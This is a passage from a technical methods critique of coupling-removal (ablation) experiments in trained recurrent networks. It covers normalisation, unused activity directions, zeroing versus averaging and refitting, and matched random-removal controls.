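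Normalised sensitivity compares groups fairly only if damage grows in proportion to the amount removed. Once a network has failed completely, removing more can't make it much worse, so a large group scores low because of its size. A tiny group can also score high even if removing it has a barely noticeable effect. Dräger therefore treats the raw increase as the main result and uses the normalised increase to find small groups with a disproportionate effect.

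### Couplings in unused directions

Dräger concedes that removing a coupling can be harmless for a reason unrelated to the Schur form. The tasks are simple, so the network's activity may occupy only a few directions. A coupling that lies outside them, or outside what the readout uses, can be removed without harm, and almost any other change confined to these unused directions would be equally harmless. The experiments do not distinguish this explanation from the claim that a particular type of coupling is redundant. Dräger proposes measuring how much the removed directions overlap with the principal components of activity, the readout and the states visited in each condition.

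The overlap with principal components can mislead, as in the networks of Schuessler and colleagues. In Hawes and Nolan's agent, the sixth component explained 4.1% of the variance, but fixing it at zero reduced the reward on uncued trials by 93%. The products of p_i, t_ij and g_j are a better guide because they include the effect on the output. For a tanh network, g_j should come from recorded activity and p_i from the Jacobians along the same run.

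A network may also start using previously unused directions when its inputs change. With only the five leading singular modes of W, Hawes and Nolan's agent still collected over 75% of the rewards at the speeds it had trained on. At half speed, a network with 128 modes collected none on trials without a cue. Removing the weak connections from later modes to either of the two leading modes also reduced this reward to zero at that speed, while removing the connections into later modes left it above 99%. Dräger's copying network likewise depends on connections from weaker to leading modes, although the two analyses use different modes. Removal tests should therefore include inputs outside the training range, such as added noise or a longer replay, before anyone calls a coupling redundant.

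### Zeroing, averaging and refitting

Setting a coupling to zero removes everything it transmits, including any constant part. If mode j is active at a steady level, mode i loses a constant input that works like an offset, and performance on the task may drop even though the coupling carried no information. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026), a study of language models, notes that zero is an arbitrary value for a component's activity and repeats its main experiments with averages instead. For a coupling, this means replacing t_ij·g_j(t) with its average over many sequences. One can also insert the signal from a different sequence, which tests whether the coupling carries information about the current one. Replacement values can also pass false information to the rest of a network, which *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) calls spoofing. That paper proposes using the constant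 that harms performance least, which reduces the problem but does not eliminate it.

The copying network has no offsets, starts from the zero state and uses tanh, so reversing the sign of every input reverses the sign of every state. If each list is as likely as its negative, every mode therefore averages zero. The cues in the sine and integration tasks need not have this symmetry, so using the average instead of zero could give different results there.

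Refitting the readout after a removal tests what a new readout can recover, rather than how the removal affects the original output. In the network with eigenvalues 0.9 and 0.8 and a coupling of 1, the input enters the second mode and the readout reads the first, so removing the coupling makes the output zero. A refitted readout can use the second mode, which decays as 0.8^t after a pulse, to recover the size of the pulse at any single moment. It can't reproduce the original rise and fall unless the analyst also refits the input so that it enters both modes.

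Dräger's accuracies thus describe what the trained network depends on with its existing input and readout. The list may still be present in the state at an accuracy of 0.64. Even if refitting restored full accuracy, the original network could still have relied on the couplings. Reporting accuracy both before and after refitting would distinguish lost information from information that the existing readout can no longer decode.

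### Random removals of the same size

A drop in performance is hard to interpret without knowing how much damage an arbitrary change of the same size would do. In *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025) removed grammatical information from the language model BERT and measured how well it still predicted words. Removing 779 directions related to sentence structure with one method lowered accuracy from 94% to 9%, but removing 779 random directions lowered it to 5%. Random removal also did more damage for one of the two other properties they tested, so in two of three cases the drop was no evidence that the model used the information. A more precise method removed only 41 directions for sentence structure and lowered accuracy to 79%, while removing 41 random directions left it at 94%.

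Dräger's experiments have no such control, but one would be easy to add:

1. Draw random sets of couplings from the whole of T, with the same total squared size as the group under test. Taking them only from T keeps the eigenvalues unchanged. Remove whole coupling blocks, not single entries.

2. If the group is too large to match, as the couplings inside the leading group may be, shrink it instead of removing it. Multiplying its entries by 1 − f changes W by f times the group's norm, so a suitable f makes the change as large as any smaller removal.

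3. Match the activity that the couplings carry as well as their size, using the average of (t_ij·g_j)² over the run. Otherwise the random sets may consist mostly of couplings that the network never uses, and any busy group would look special by comparison.

4. Check that activity stays within its usual range after each removal. When Hawes and Nolan multiplied all recurrent weights by 1.1, the reward fell to 12.8% and the state moved far from its normal path. A failure of this kind reveals little about the role of any one connection.

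5. Compare the targeted result with the distribution over, say, a thousand random sets. In the copying network, the 0.639 would be good evidence for a special role of the weaker modes if nearly all matched removals left accuracy well above it.

The control has to be repeated on independently trained networks, because random sets drawn from one network cannot show how solutions vary. Dräger trained copying networks with three sizes and four constructions but reports removals for only two, one with a free matrix and one Cayley network, both with 72 units. The other tasks have three networks each. In the integration task, the weaker-to-leading couplings have an average effect of 0.37 with a standard error of 0.16, which implies a standard deviation between networks of about 0.28, close to the effect itself. The results show that trained solutions can depend on these couplings, but there are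 too few networks to tell how often they do.
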